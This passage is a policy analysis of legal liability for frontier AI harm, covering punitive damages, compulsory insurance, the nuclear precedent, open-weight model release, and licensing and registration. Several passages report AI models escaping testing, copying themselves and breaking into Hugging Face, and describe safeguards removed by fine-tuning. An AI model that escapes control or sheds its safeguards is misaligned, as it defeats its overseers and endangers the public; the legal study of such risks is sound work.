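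The accident makes the risk harder to estimate. It shows that something was wrong with the system, but it also makes a catastrophe from that system less likely, because the company will probably withdraw it. Weil wants the jury to ignore both effects and estimate the risk as it should have looked to the developer beforehand. Experts could still use the accident to decide which routes to catastrophe to examine. But it seems hard for jurors who have just heard from several hundred sick patients to use the accident this way without letting it affect how large they judge the risk to be.

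Each side would call experts, and Weil expects them to disagree, but he is not very worried about this. Juries already put dollar amounts on pain and suffering, and companies respond to what they expect to pay, so he thinks rough estimates are good enough as long as they are not consistently too high or too low.

This argument works for awards a company can pay, but it is weaker for awards near the limit of the company's assets. Suppose the correct award is $40 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $10 billion or $70 billion. The average award is correct, but a company with $50 billion in assets would pay either $10 billion or $50 billion, an average of only $30 billion. Because bankruptcy limits only the awards that are too high, even unbiased juries would deter the company too little.

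Juries may also consistently misjudge the risk. Experts' estimates of catastrophic AI risk differ by several orders of magnitude, and the award is proportional to the jury's estimate. If a jury in the earlier illustration put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10 million instead of 1 in 10,000, it would award $9.5 million instead of $9.5 billion. A developer that expected most jurors to find the catastrophe far-fetched could treat punitive damages as a minor expense.

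The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed "foom liability", which would give juries less discretion. Punitive damages would rise by a fixed formula with the number of items an accident matched on a checklist of ways AI might kill everyone. Weil objects that the formula is fairly arbitrary, that it weights every item equally, and that many items have no yes-or-no answer, for instance when a system can only partly improve itself. He would still welcome a simpler formula than his own if researchers could find one that tracked the risk closely, and he notes that a legislature could require juries to use it.

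Weil's argument that liability demands less knowledge than detailed safety rules is weaker for punitive damages. A jury would not need to design a safeguard, but under Weil's formula it would need to estimate the chance of disaster, and the damages would differ by a factor of 1,000 depending on whether it chose 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. A regulator can require a useful test without knowing which estimate is right.

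### Malice, recklessness and the Constitution

American courts could not simply start awarding these damages. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, which Ramakrishnan quotes, reserves punitive damages for "outrageous" conduct that comes from an evil motive or reckless indifference to others' rights. A company that released a model after careful testing would not ordinarily meet that standard, even if it were strictly liable for the harm. Weil says removing this requirement would be much harder than persuading courts to apply strict liability. Courts could classify AI as an abnormally dangerous activity without changing the rule for other industries, but he sees no similar way for them to relax the punitive damages rule for AI alone.

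Weil has a respectable argument for changing it. If a company pays for only one in ten of the injuries it causes, because most victims never discover who was responsible, ordinary damages will deter it too little. Multiplying the damages by ten in the cases that succeed would correct this, whether the company was malicious or careless. Shavell and another scholar of law and economics, A. Mitchell Polinsky, made this argument decades ago, and courts did not adopt it. Weil told AXRP that courts were unlikely to accept it from him when they had not accepted it from two more prestigious scholars. Many judges and lawyers also think punitive damages should express society's disapproval, which makes little sense if the company did nothing wrong.

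Some developers might owe punitive damages under the existing rule. A company could be reckless if it ignored its own staff's warnings of a specific, serious danger and released the model. It is much less clear that a company is reckless because its chief executive has said that AI might cause human extinction. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a public statement about that risk in 2023. The statement shows that they knew of a general danger, but a court would want to know what each company did about it.

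The US Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would satisfy the due process clause, which protects defendants from arbitrary punishment. In the illustration, the victims receive $200 million in compensation and $9.5 billion in punitive damages, a ratio of 47.5 to 1.

The Court has sometimes accepted larger ratios when the defendant's conduct could have done much more harm. In *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld a $10 million punitive award on top of $19,000 in actual damages, partly because a dishonest scheme over drilling rights could have cost the intended victim millions. This helps Weil, who says in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that no precedent exists for basing punitive damages on risks that never came about.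 But the potential victim in *TXO* was a party to the lawsuit. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the case, a group that would include nearly everyone killed in an AI catastrophe.

State legislatures can drop the malice or recklessness requirement, and Weil thinks a statute might also ease the constitutional problem by giving companies fair warning of what they could owe. Fair warning is one of the Court's concerns, but a statute would not by itself resolve the objections about the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages and about people who aren't part of the case. A state that enacted Weil's formula would probably face a long legal fight, and developers would not know until it ended whether the rule would survive.

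### Making developers insure

Compulsory insurance would make developers pay before any accident. Insurers have to charge more when a loss is more likely, so a risky developer would pay a higher annual premium than a safer one. A judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy this insurance voluntarily, because the premiums would cover losses that would otherwise fall on its victims.

Weil wants the required cover to increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. A regulator would estimate the most harm a model could do, and the developer could deploy it only if an insurer sold it enough cover at a price it could afford. Weil prefers this to a simple yes or no from a licensing agency. It also partly addresses the problem of executives who dismiss catastrophic risk, because the developer would have to convince an insurer with its own money at stake. Harvard College's (2026) notice for a talk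 Weil gave that February still lists insurance requirements alongside strict liability and punitive damages.

Insurance is most useful when the policy is larger than the company's own assets. A start-up worth $500 million could do $10 billion of harm, and a $10 billion policy would put a price on losses the start-up would otherwise ignore. The developer with $50 billion could already pay for a $10 billion loss, so the same policy would not cover any of the $950 billion it could not pay. Weil would begin with a low estimate of what is insurable and let companies prove that they could buy more. If a developer found $100 billion of cover, ordinary damages would apply up to that amount, and only larger risks would count towards punitive damages.

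Some insurers have instead been moving away from covering harm caused by AI. In 2025, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, produced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from ordinary business liability policies, for use from January 2026. Because of such exclusions, a law requiring a developer to hold "liability insurance" might achieve nothing unless it said which AI risks the policy had to cover. The clauses do not prove that AI is uninsurable, since an insurer can exclude it from a general policy and still sell separate cover for it.

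### The nuclear precedent

Cristian Trout, who proposed limiting strict liability to serious AI events, based his scheme on nuclear power liability. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, he recommends strict, exclusive and capped liability for developers, with mandatory insurance. Exclusive liability means victims can claim only from the developer, not from its suppliers or the businesses that use its model. The scheme would also cover events that could easily have been catastrophic, but Trout does not propose Weil's punitive damages for them.

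The Price-Anderson Act has capped the liability of American nuclear operators since 1957. In 2024, operators had to carry $500 million of private insurance for each large power plant site. If an accident cost more, the owners of all the country's large reactors would share the excess, up to about $158 million for each reactor. Together these sums came to roughly $16 billion. Every owner therefore has a financial interest in how carefully the others run their plants.

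Bankruptcy already caps a company's liability, so the company ignores losses above its assets. Trout argues that a legal cap well above those assets, with insurance up to the cap, would make the company pay for more of the risk than it does now. He thinks premiums would be prohibitive without a cap. He also argues that raising the cap far above about $200 billion would reduce developers' activity without making them more careful.

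That last point does not justify capping liability at $200 billion if the remaining risk is large. Weil's case for strict liability depends partly on reducing activity whose harm exceeds its benefits. He rejects the Price-Anderson model for AI on similar grounds, arguing that a cap makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims. But Trout is right that an unlimited debt no company can pay adds little deterrence. A $200 billion cap backed by real insurance could deter more than unlimited liability for a firm worth $50 billion.

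Exclusive liability reduces litigation and lets insurers commit more money to a single policy, but under it, a power company that carelessly gave a model control of its grid would owe the victims nothing. Trout accepts this because he thinks developers are usually better placed than users to prevent a catastrophe, especially as models become more autonomous.

He also cites the nuclear industry as evidence that insurers can do more than pay claims. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells all the third-party liability cover, employs specialised engineers to inspect plants regularly and shares their recommendations with its customers. A second insurer, owned by the utilities, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants and spreads good practice. In one case, a utility ignored the institute's warnings, so the institute took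 them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. These insurers worked alongside a powerful government regulator, so their record is weak evidence that insurance would be enough without one.

### When insurers reduce risk

Insurance can also make accidents more likely. A company that knows somebody else will pay has less reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers do enough to outweigh this effect. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a stake in the answer, though he says it did not fund the research.

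Insurers can make customers more careful by leaving part of the loss with them, charging more for bad practices, carrying out inspections, or refusing to insure a company. They sometimes pay for safety research as well. For example, American car insurers jointly fund an institute that tests how well vehicles protect people in a crash. However, Trout cites the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who collected cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information.

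According to Trout, insurers can improve safety most when a company faces little other pressure to be safe. Customers may stop buying a product that injures them, which gives its maker a reason to fix it, but people who don't do business with the company lack that power. Insurers can also do more when a company could not pay the damages it would owe, has overconfident founders or is racing for market share. He therefore expects the greatest benefit from insuring rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders. In one of his examples, a model escapes during testing, copies itself to other servers and commits several serious cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. OpenAI's agents did a less serious version of this seven months later. He does not expect insurance to stop deliberate attacks, since an attacker cannot buy cover for them.

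Trout's best evidence on judgment-proof firms comes from environmental law. He cites studies by Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins (1990) and by Judson Boomhower (2019) as strong evidence that firms take less care when they cannot pay for the damage, and Boomhower's study of drilling companies as evidence that compulsory insurance can help. These studies support the basic mechanism, but insurers can learn from many past oil leaks and have no comparable record of AI catastrophes. Trout's analysis is mostly theoretical, and he does not estimate how much safer insurance would make AI.

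He concludes that the benefits would probably not appear without carefully designed legislation. He opposes a broad requirement to buy AI insurance because insurers could meet it with policies for small, routine claims. He would require cover for catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude, and encourage a single specialised insurer, preferably one that the developers own together. A developer could not satisfy the law by setting up its own insurance company, because its own money would still be at risk.

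A single insurer could pay for safety research without competitors copying the results, and developers could not shop around for the most lenient inspector. But car insurers can spread a bad year's losses across millions of drivers, while this insurer would cover only a handful of developers, who use similar methods and might all discover the same flaw at once. For losses beyond what the insurer could bear, Trout suggests that the government act as reinsurer, as it does for terrorism. The public would then carry part of the risk again, and developers would take less care unless the government charged them for that risk.

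An insurer also has only a limited interest in safety, because it never pays more than the policy promises. If the policy covers up to $200 billion, the insurer has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $300 billion or $3 trillion, just as a developer with $50 billion has none to care about harm beyond that amount. Nor does the insurer have a reason to charge for the risk of human extinction, since nobody would be left to make a claim. To reduce that risk, a government would have to stop a dangerous system before its release, as licensing is meant to do.

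## Responsibility for harm from released model weights

The consensus paper's main text does not single out open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues wanted companies to be held responsible for harms from "their models", which on an ordinary reading still includes a model after its developer publishes the weights. The clause they added in 2024 on "deploying" unpredictable systems is harder to apply to open-weight models, because a company that publishes weights may leave all deployment to others.

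Another passage in the 2024 version affects open release more directly, although it concerns regulation rather than liability. The scientists wanted governments to be ready to require access controls for exceptionally capable future systems, along with security that could withstand state-level hackers. A developer that let anyone download the weights could not meet those requirements.

The statement from the October 2023 meeting near Oxford, published by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, recommends that registration cover "open-source copies and derivatives". It also recommends that shutdowns for crossing red lines cover "all copies", which would be impossible once other people had downloaded the weights. Neither recommendation would make anyone liable for harm.

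Explicit demands for liability came from others. In *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence*, Fernandez (2023) asked the European Union to include both commercial and non-commercial open-source systems in its planned rules. Six days later, David Evan Harris, a Berkeley researcher who used to work at Meta, argued in *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI* (Harris, 2023) that open models deserved no exemptions. He thanked Stuart Russell among dozens of others for their help but wrote that the views were his alone, so the article is not evidence of what Russell wanted.

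### After the weights are public

Meta released its Llama 2 model in 2023 with a 27-page guide to responsible use. Others soon produced a version called Llama 2 Uncensored, which anyone could download from Hugging Face. One of Harris's students installed it on a laptop in 15 minutes and got compelling, though not fully coherent, answers about how to build a bomb. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced open models with every guardrail deliberately removed.

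Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* describes research on fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Small, seemingly harmless changes can make a model behave in unintended ways, and standard tests often miss the problem.

Customers can sometimes remove a hosted model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, but Ramakrishnan points out that the company may notice and cut them off. A developer that releases a model's weights loses this control, which matters even when nobody misuses the model. If the developer discovers that its chatbot encourages suicidal users, for example, it can correct only the copies it runs itself. Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive tampering, but Ramakrishnan says they have not succeeded and may never do so.

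The developer also has to decide whether to release the weights before it knows everything the model can do. Later fine-tuning, or better software around the model, may bring out abilities that the developer's tests missed.

### A vaccine model and an outbreak

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a large general-purpose model trained to refuse questions about making dangerous viruses. A small software firm fine-tunes the model to help vaccine researchers and publishes the result. The fine-tuning weakens the refusals, but the firm doesn't notice. A year later, a man uses the firm's version to help him make a virus that kills 150 people.

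The man is liable but could pay almost nothing. The firm knew what data it had used and could have repeated the developer's safety tests, so it had a good chance of catching the problem. But those tests might have missed it, and a small firm could not compensate 150 families either.

The developer could easily have foreseen that somebody would weaken the refusals, since people had done so to many earlier models. Experts had also warned about biological misuse. Although the developer could not have foreseen this particular firm or this man, courts usually judge foreseeability more generally, and by that standard the harm was probably foreseeable.

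The developer could have prevented the harm only before it released the weights. It could have left dangerous biological information out of the training data. Harris concedes that fine-tuning could restore that knowledge, but he thinks the extra work would stop some people. The developer could also have tested the model with its safeguards removed, or given the weights only to vaccine researchers.

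If the developer took the cheaper precautions and the model was still dangerous, the families would have to argue that publishing the weights was itself careless. They would have a better case than people injured by a hosted model, because the developer could have offered the same model through a website instead of abandoning it. Suppose the model would bring people $3 billion in benefits if its weights were published and $2.6 billion if it were hosted. The burden of hosting it would then be only $400 million, and under the Hand test, publishing would be careless if hosting would avert more than that in expected loss.

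Industry custom would help the families less. Transformer notes that developers alone decide whether to release open-weight models, with no shared standards. The Centre for Future Generations gives an example from 2025, when Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make weapons of mass destruction, while the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. The families could still point to OpenAI, which said that year it would test its planned open-weight model for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and then delayed the release over safety concerns.

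The developer would also argue that the firm and the man had broken the chain of causation. This argument is weak if the families have already shown that publication was negligent because of what other people were likely to do. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, another person's act, even a crime, does not excuse a defendant if the likelihood of that act is what made the defendant's conduct negligent.

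Under the Restatement passage on car dealers that Ramakrishnan quotes, a judge could still stop the case on policy grounds before it reached a jury. If a state's courts treated open release the same way, they might rule that the developer owed the victims no duty.

Finally, the families would have to prove which model the man had used. A company that hosts a model can search its records, but if the man ran the weights at home, the evidence would be on his own computer, and he may have destroyed it.

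### Three rules for modified models

Harris would apply the same rules to open and closed models. Developers would be liable for negligence and for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which he thinks could include every risk in his article, from scams and deepfake pornography to biological weapons. The developer in the outbreak would almost certainly be liable. But Harris does not say whether he would make an exception for misuse that a developer could not reasonably have prevented. Without that exception, his rule would come close to the general strict liability for misuse that Ramakrishnan rejects, under which a developer would be liable for a theft because its model had earlier taught the thief to program.

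Harris would also make websites that distribute open models, and cloud companies that host them, partly liable. Liability could lead websites to stop offering a dangerous model, which could slow its spread but would not end it. Hugging Face eventually removed GPT-4Chan, a model trained to imitate hateful posts, but by then people had downloaded it more than 1,500 times, and it remained available elsewhere.

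California's legislature divided responsibility more exactly in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. The bill would have required a company that trained a very large model to take reasonable care to stop the model and its derivatives from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm. This duty would have covered versions that other people had fine-tuned, unless the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Anyone who did that much fine-tuning would have become the developer of a new model and taken on the duty for it.

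The small firm in the outbreak would have spent far less, so the original developer would have remained responsible for the firm's version. This makes sense for open models, because people can remove safeguards cheaply. But the limit was based on spending instead of danger. A firm could spend $50,000 on virology data and add most of a model's danger without being treated as its developer, while another that spent $11 million on improving a model's Portuguese might take on full responsibility.

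SB 1047's standard of reasonable care resembled the one in the consensus paper. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI called the bill's rules reasonable but argued for adding strict liability, at least for harm from building systems with unpredictable capabilities and uncontrollable behaviour.

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 bill on catastrophic harm includes a clause on open weights. A developer that publishes weights would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any deployment of the model, or of a model derived from it, within five years of release. The developer would be liable however carefully it had tested the model. The bill sets a threshold of 100 deaths for catastrophic harm and would exempt some small firms.

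The bill's general rule makes developers liable for "all catastrophic harm" from a frontier model, and the bill does not specify whether the open-weight clause replaces that rule. A court might read the clause as a limit on open developers' liability. A developer that keeps its weights private would then have broader liability than an open one, covering unforeseeable catastrophes with no five-year limit, even though it has much more control over its model. A court might instead read the clause as extending liability to derived models too weak to count as frontier models, in which case open developers would get no special leniency. The Future of Life Institute's summary does not resolve the ambiguity, so a legislature that adopts the bill would need to.

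A time limit has some justification, because without one a developer could never know when its liability had ended. By the sixth year, newer models would probably have made the old one unremarkable. But people would still have the weights, and new techniques might have made the model more capable than it was at release. If the outbreak happened in the sixth year and the clause did limit liability, the families would have to rely on other law.

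The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill includes a defence for unforeseeable alterations. That defence would probably fail in the outbreak case, because fine-tuning that weakens refusals is so common.

Rules that cover only very large models would miss some of the harm that open models already cause. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) notes that people use models with well under 10 billion parameters to make sexual images of children and of adults who have not consented.

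### Counting only the added risk

Advocates of open models object that these rules blame developers for dangers that would exist anyway. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2024) urged the NTIA to compare the risks of open models with those of closed models and other technologies such as the internet. Any additional risk from open models is called marginal risk. If a model only repeats what a criminal could find with a search engine, publishing it does not add to the danger.

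If an attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $50 billion disaster with existing tools, and a 1.2 in 10,000 chance with a new open model, publishing the model raises the expected loss from $5 million to $6 million. Under the Hand test, a court would compare the benefits of publication with the extra $1 million, because withholding the model would avoid only that much. A fault standard therefore already counts only the added risk, as the advocates ask.

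This idea is harder to apply after a disaster. If an attacker used the model and succeeded, there is a five-in-six chance that he would have succeeded without it. A claimant normally has to show that the defendant's conduct probably made the difference, so the developer would owe nothing. If the court instead required proof only that the attacker had used the model, the developer would owe the full $50 billion, and its expected liability before release would be $6 million. Neither result matches the $1 million of risk that the developer added. A court could award a sixth of the loss, but American courts seldom divide damages this way.

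SB 1047 contained a simpler version of the advocates' test. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from other public sources.

Comparing each model with existing tools can also hide a gradual increase in danger. If ten developers in turn each raised the attacker's chance by 0.2 in 10,000, each could say it had added little, but together they would have tripled the risk. The Centre for Future Generations adds that the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety, because models are improving quickly.

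An article in Tech Policy Press, responding to a recent industry campaign against restrictions on Chinese open models, agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea. But it argues that their ordinary use poses significant and foreseeable risks, so companies should have to reduce those risks to acceptable levels whether or not they publish the weights.

### Whether liability would end open release

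Strict liability would threaten open release more than hosted services. A company that sells access to a model can raise its price to cover the damages it expects to pay. A company that gives the weights away cannot do this, nor can it cut off a dangerous user or even count the copies, so its simplest protection would be to stop releasing them.

Safety research would suffer if that happened. Ramakrishnan explains that interpretability research, which examines how a model works internally, usually requires access to the weights. Open release lets academics and independent researchers do this work outside the frontier companies, and it may also reduce those companies' market power. The wider economic benefits are harder to establish. The Centre for Future Generations reports that the code-sharing site GitHub had nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, about twice as many as a year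 earlier, but it acknowledges that few studies have measured the economic effect of advanced open-weight models.

Developers could preserve some of these benefits through what Ramakrishnan calls structured release, in which trusted researchers receive the weights and the public uses a hosted version. Liability would give developers a reason to choose this arrangement over full publication. However, a company could refuse access to researchers likely to criticise it.

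Liability in one country might also have little effect on what people can download. The NTIA warned that if other countries with capable developers do not restrict open weights, the risks will persist whatever the United States does. Its warning was about restrictions on release, but liability has the same problem. The Future of Life Institute's bill would apply to any frontier model accessed from within the state, including a Chinese developer's open model. People harmed by that model would still struggle to collect damages from a company with no American assets.

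American developers might also have a constitutional defence. Some commenters argued to the NTIA that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers publishing model weights, as some courts have held it does for open-source software. A developer could make the same argument if victims sued over a release.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The risk that an open release adds depends partly on what closed models can already do. The NTIA's plan for monitoring open models includes the gap in capabilities between open and closed models. The Centre for Future Generations cites a 2024 report by the research group Epoch AI, which found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In 2025, DeepSeek's models narrowed the gap, while Meta's open-weight Llama 4 fell short of expectations. Developers have since replaced the models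 compared in the 2024 report.

Advocates can argue that a short gap between open and closed models makes open release less dangerous, since a criminal could use a closed model with similar abilities. This argument works only if the criminal can get round the closed model's safeguards about as easily as he could misuse the open model. Ramakrishnan cites a 2025 report in which the UK AI Security Institute said it found weaknesses in every system it tested, but that the best-protected models required longer and more sophisticated attacks for some kinds of harmful request. A criminal who had a model's weights would not need to make that effort.

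Because of the gap, open developers also have advance warning of dangers such as the help with biological threats that OpenAI reported in June 2026. If the 2024 range still held, open models would reach the same level between November 2026 and April 2028. A developer that released such a model without testing for this ability would struggle to persuade a court that the danger was unforeseeable.

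## Liability compared with licensing and registration

Registration and licensing apply before a model has caused harm, and Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to be able to use both alongside liability. In the October 2023 version of the consensus paper, they gave each measure a different purpose.

| Systems | What the scientists wanted | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier systems | Registration, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, and monitoring of model development and supercomputer use | To show governments what developers are building |
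| Systems with hazardous capabilities | Safety standards, and liability for harm that developers can reasonably foresee and prevent | To prevent harm and encourage spending on safety |
| Exceptionally capable future systems | Governments ready to license development, pause it, control access and require strong security | To hold developers back until adequate protections exist |

Bengio and colleagues wrote that governments "must be prepared to license" the development of the systems in the last row, not that every frontier model should need a licence straight away. Under their proposals, a company training an ordinary frontier model in 2023 would have had to register it, and might have had to pay for harm it caused, but would not have needed permission. The scientists also wanted regulators to test advanced systems before deployment, which would amount to licensing only if the regulator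 could refuse permission.

Other people called for licensing that year, and *Certified Safe* (2024), a report on how governments could approve frontier AI, lists several of them. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, supported licensing requirements in testimony to the US Senate. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licences that would depend on a developer's risk management, testing and incident reporting. Bengio had also included licences in his Senate testimony in July 2023, so the group's position was more cautious than his own.

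The group's position was closer to that of *Frontier AI Regulation*, which accepted licensing only for the riskiest activities, where other kinds of regulation seemed inadequate. It warned that licensing the systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger. It also distinguished a licence to deploy a model from a licence to develop one. A deployment licence resembles the permits in other dangerous industries, but it comes too late if somebody steals the model first or the model does harm during testing. The scientists wanted licensing to cover development. Only a development licence could have covered OpenAI's test of the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

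The scientists did not say how a government would recognise an exceptionally capable system. Their one example was a model that "could circumvent human control". OpenAI's agents circumvented human control in a narrow sense when they escaped. A licensing law would need a clearer test that a developer could apply before training, when nobody yet knows exactly what the model will be able to do.

### Four tests for choosing between liability and regulation

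In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1984) identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: whether the authorities or private parties know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for the harm it did, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Liability has the advantage when a company understands its activity better than officials do, because it lets the company choose the precautions. Frontier developers know far more about their models than governments do. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) pointed out that policymakers knew only what the companies had chosen to disclose. But developers cannot predict everything their models will do, and they can only guess what their rivals have built. A regulator with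 access to every developer might notice that three companies had suffered the same failure. It might also know more about who is likely to misuse a model, such as terrorist groups trying to make a weapon. Developers' greater knowledge of their models therefore favours liability for most risks, but less strongly than it would in an industry that understood its own product.

The test of ability to pay favours regulation for the largest disasters, because a developer has no financial reason to consider losses beyond its own assets. It does not favour regulation for a $50 million loss, which the leading developers could pay. Dean Ball, who is sceptical of using tort law to govern frontier AI, argues in Hyperdimensional that liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend not to think about such extreme losses. If he is right, even a company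 that could pay for a disaster might do too little to prevent it.

A company can also escape a lawsuit because its victims never identify it, or because each of them has lost too little to sue. In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), the legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that companies have little incentive to prevent rare, society-wide harms, such as AI systems destabilising political institutions, and that regulators should prepare for these harms in advance. If AI-written propaganda made 50 million voters trust an election slightly less, no single voter could prove a loss in court. A regulator could act, though it would have trouble deciding what standard to set.

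When victims do know that a frontier model was involved, the developer may face too many lawsuits. Ball cites Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese start-up that used models from Alibaba and the American developer Anthropic. If a business deployed Manus and the agent injured somebody, Anthropic would be by far the easiest company to sue, however little it had contributed to the injury. A fault standard would give Anthropic a defence, but the company would still have to pay legal fees.

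Shavell (2012) showed that negligence law is cheaper to enforce than regulation because courts examine a company's conduct only if harm occurs. Suppose developers release 100 models and three do serious harm. Inspecting every model at $2 million each would cost $200 million, while court cases over the three harmful ones at $10 million each would cost $30 million. This advantage matters less for frontier AI, because there are few developers to inspect and one harmful release could be a catastrophe. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. According to Ball, victims receive only about half of the money awarded in tort litigation, with lawyers' fees and administration taking most of the rest, whereas about 85 per cent reaches victims under the federal programme for vaccine injuries.

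Shavell concluded that governments should directly regulate activities with significant hazards to health or the environment, and leave typical torts mainly to liability. A frontier model doesn't fit neatly into either group, since it can give one person bad tax advice, which is suited to liability, and help another make a virus, which is suited to regulation. The scientists' division between liability and regulation is roughly consistent with this. They relied on liability for systems with hazardous capabilities, some of which could do more damage than a developer could pay for, but they also wanted safety standards for those systems.

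A further reason to use both tools on the same model comes from Shavell (1983), who argued in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that neither regulation nor liability is likely to reduce risk by the right amount on its own, and that using them together is generally better. Suppose a regulator cannot tell which models are most dangerous, so it requires every developer to spend $10 million on testing. One developer knows that another $15 million of testing would avert $30 million in expected harm. The rule gives it no reason to spend the extra money, but liability does if the developer expects to pay for more than half of the harm. A second developer facing the same choice might expect to pay for only a tenth, because its victims could rarely trace their injuries to it. It would skip the extra testing, but the rule would still make it spend the first $10 million.

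### What registration would require

Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the consensus paper, had described a registration scheme three months earlier with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly. They wanted governments to register large generative models roughly as capable as GPT-4 or slightly more so. In the United States, a secure office in a department such as Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the register. Developers would have to describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the weights or the data.

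Under the registration scheme that Hadfield and colleagues proposed, unlike under licensing, officials would not have to judge a model safe before anyone used it. Deploying or using an unregistered model would still be illegal. A developer that deceived officials could lose its registration, and its customers would then have to stop using the model. This is close to the power to revoke a licence, except that the government could not use it against an honest developer merely because its model was dangerous. Hadfield and colleagues saw registration as a foundation for later licensing, for instance of models that help manage the power grid.

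*AI Model Registries* (2024), by McKernon, Glasser and colleagues including Hadfield, sets out a fuller scheme that would require developers to report a model before deploying it publicly. This requirement could miss models that do harm during internal testing. The scientists' proposal was broader in this respect because it also included monitoring of model development.

### How safety records become evidence

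Records that a developer makes for a regulator can later help an injured person sue. Suppose a developer reports to the register in March that its new model can find flaws in the software that runs waterworks. It claims in its safety case that a filter blocks 99 per cent of requests for that kind of help. In November, criminals use the model to shut down a city's water supply, and investigators discover that the filter had never blocked more than 80 per cent.

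The developer could hardly call the attack unforeseeable after what it told the register. The safety case would help prove breach, because in it the developer had named a level of protection it considered achievable. Under the 2024 version of the consensus paper, the false claim would be a reason for liability even without proof of carelessness.

The claim could also help prove causation. Out of every 100 dangerous requests, the real filter let through 20, and the promised filter would have let through one. If the promised filter would also have stopped everything the real one did, it would have stopped 19 of those 20, so a typical request that got through the real filter would have had a 95 per cent chance of being stopped by the promised one.

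This argument would be weaker if the criminals were persistent. If they had rephrased the request 100 times, and each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, they would have had a 63 per cent chance of getting past even the promised filter. The developer could then argue that keeping its promise would probably not have prevented the attack.

Registration records can help victims only if the victims can see them. Hadfield and colleagues wanted developers to disclose information to the government in confidence, so that rivals could not learn their trade secrets. They did not discuss lawsuits. A court could order a developer to produce its own copy of the records, unless the law that created the register forbade this. Lawmakers might be tempted to forbid it, because developers may disclose less if they expect a jury to read what they disclose.

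Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic, and argue that transparency reduces the liability of responsible developers. In their comparison of industries, nuclear regulation discourages what they call the "strategic overlooking" of risks, and aviation relies on rigorous checks by third parties. In healthcare, it is hard to assign responsibility when people and AI systems make decisions together. Cybersecurity requires different kinds of transparency for the risks of developing a system and the risks of deploying it.

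The liability rule determines whether good records protect a developer. Under negligence law, or the scientists' similar standard, a detailed record of sensible decisions may be a company's best defence. Under strict liability, proof of care is no defence, so the record would matter mainly in disputes about causation or punitive damages. A fault standard therefore gives a careful developer more reason than strict liability does to document its decisions, but it gives much less reason to a developer that knows of a hazard and has decided not to fix it.

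### When obeying the rules is a defence

A developer that registers its model, passes an audit and meets every published standard can still cause harm, and compliance is not usually a complete defence. A reader commenting on Ball's essay in Hyperdimensional wrote that American carmakers follow international safety standards for software partly so they can export their cars, but that the standards offer them little protection from lawsuits at home.

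A legislature could give compliance more weight by telling courts to presume that a compliant developer took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise. It could also create a safe harbour, which would protect the developer from some claims altogether. According to Ball, many American states have given defences to companies whose products had a federal regulator's approval or otherwise met its standards.

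How much compliance should protect a developer from liability depends on how much the regulator knows. In the earlier example, one developer knew that $15 million of extra testing was worthwhile, but the regulator did not. If compliance with the $10 million rule were a complete defence, that developer would lose its financial reason to do the extra testing. A defence is easier to justify if the regulator examined the specific danger and the developer told it everything relevant. The scientists did not say whether compliance should be a defence.

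### Ball's objection to courts, and his alternative

Ball wants a safe harbour partly because he doesn't trust courts to set technical policy. If lawmakers leave frontier AI to tort law, he argues, judges and juries with no particular expertise will probably write the first substantive safety standards, on whatever subjects come before them. Most cases end in dismissal or settlement, so there would be few useful rulings. He also worries that one bad ruling could set the American industry back by more than a month while it competes with China.

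Juries' lack of expertise is a real problem, but they already decide whether surgeons and aircraft makers were careless, with help from expert witnesses. They would also have less to work out if regulators published safety standards, as the scientists wanted. Such standards would answer much of Ball's objection without giving developers immunity.

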